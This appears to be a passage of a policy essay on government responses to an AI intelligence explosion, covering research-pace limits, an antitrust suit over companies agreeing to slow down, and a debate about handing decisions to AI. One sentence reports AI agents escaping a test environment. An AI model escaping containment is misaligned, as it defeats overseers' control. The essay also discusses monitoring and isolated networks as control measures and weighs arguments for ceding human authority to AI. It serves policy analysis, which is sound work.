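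Knowledge of particular AI systems would quickly go out of date in an intelligence explosion, but general training would stay useful for longer. An official who understands how developers test AI, and why a test can mislead, could apply that knowledge to a new model.

### Limiting the pace of AI research

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to limit automated AI research. Governments could require strong monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or restrict how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research programs after an incident, and require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Each option would make research slower or more expensive, which is partly intended.

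A company or country that accepts these limits alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't slow the race safely by themselves and wanted outside institutions to restrain everyone. Countries would need a way to check each other's compliance. Chan and colleagues recommend developing the technology for this now, because a government is unlikely to sign an agreement if it can't detect cheating.

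MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could instead build a large lead and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. It could promise rivals a share of the benefits to give them less reason to catch up. But trying to build a large lead looks much like racing, and rivals might speed up before the leader could slow down.

Powers to limit research are also easy to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Limits that applied automatically to any company above a published threshold would leave less room for favouritism, but would be harder to adapt when the technology changed. Courts could review individual decisions, but might not do so quickly enough.

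Some US politicians want blunter measures. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes proposals for an AI "kill switch", a halt to data centre construction and a ban on superintelligence. Halting construction would slow the growth of compute, but it would not prevent a software explosion, which could happen on existing chips.

### The antitrust dispute

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but in the United States this may be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and improving safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later.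 They argue that the companies agreed to limit competition and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and under US law similar public statements are usually not enough by themselves. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

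Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which conversations they consider lawful. That would be quicker than a new law, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

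A waiver could also do harm. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or agree on requirements that small competitors can't afford. A government official could attend the meetings to make this harder.

*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A slowdown required by law would therefore avoid most of the dispute. A company can also pause alone, but this gives its competitors time to catch up. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a test environment.

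### Starting the acceleration earlier

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest making an intelligence explosion less abrupt by starting it sooner. If developers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain when AI took over the research. Progress at its fastest would then be slower, and people would have longer to benefit from AI advice before facing the hardest decisions.

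How much this would help depends on how far software can still improve. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use in the growth equation, progress speeds up about 2.5-fold for each order of magnitude of improvement. If three orders of magnitude remained when AI took over, progress could reach about 15 times its starting pace. If developers had already made one of them, it could reach only about six times. But if 12 remained, as Forethought estimates, progress could still become thousands of times as fast even after developers used up one in advance.

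The proposal also has a clear drawback, because faster progress now leaves less time to prepare. At the recent rate of improvement, with training efficiency roughly tripling each year, a further tenfold gain would take about two years. Achieving that gain sooner would probably bring full automation closer. AI companies could also use the argument to justify racing. The proposal makes most sense if preparation is unlikely to happen until people have seen AI accelerate, and least sense if governments are already making good use of the time they have.

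### Handing decisions to AI

Governments could keep up more easily if they let AI make some decisions. In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether they should. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI.

Supporters of handing control to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that if the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive less. Once AI is better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, they say, refusing to hand over control could lead to deaths. Mills quotes Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay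 in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Others defend human control for its own sake. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Ball argues that many people in the industry accept AI taking control because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes one such person at a big AI company, who did not want AI to rule humanity but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. She objects that even hopeful visions like this leave people little say over their own future.

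Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

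The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. All of these companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and their leaders all say people should stay in control of society. Amodei also said there might need to be limits on how independently AI builds its successors, because capabilities could otherwise grow faster than people could manage.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best for decisions that people make thousands of times, with results that are easy to count. Governments rarely decide whether to ban a new weapon or recognise the rights of digital minds, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. So AI couldn't build up the same kind of safety record on these questions, and a mistake could be permanent.

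Amodei's distinction is harder to apply inside a government. If an AI identifies a problem, drafts the options and recommends one, and a minister has ten minutes to approve it, the AI has done most of the governing even though the minister formally decides. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people could gradually lose influence this way, because each transfer of work to a more competent AI seems sensible.

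Vaintrob suggests that governments set clear limits on how they use AI and agree beforehand what to do if someone crosses them. For example, a government could let AI block cyberattacks automatically but require an elected official to approve any counterattack. It would be better to settle these rules early, since officials will face the most pressure to delegate to AI when they have the least time to think.

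### How the type of explosion changes the priorities

The proposals from Chan and colleagues are mainly for a software explosion. Outsiders would see little of it, and it could be over before a legislature passed a law, so reporting rules, trigger points and emergency powers would have to exist already. A government would have only a few companies and large data centres to watch, but it couldn't count on chip shortages or construction delays to give it more time.

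In an AI-technology explosion, governments would also need information from companies that design and make chips, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to AI developers. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could limit the explosion's pace by setting safety conditions on sales. They would have to coordinate, or buyers might turn to whichever supplier set the weakest conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all. Since factories take years to build, this would have to start long before the explosion.

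A full-stack explosion would give governments more warning and enough time to hire people and pass ordinary laws. International agreements on resources would become more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such limits more easily before they have to give anything up.

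Governments probably won't know in advance which type of intelligence explosion they will face. Reporting rules and emergency powers for a software explosion are the most urgent, because that type would leave no time to create them. If progress then slowed while chip production caught up, governments could use the pause to negotiate supply agreements and pass laws they hadn't been able to pass in time earlier.
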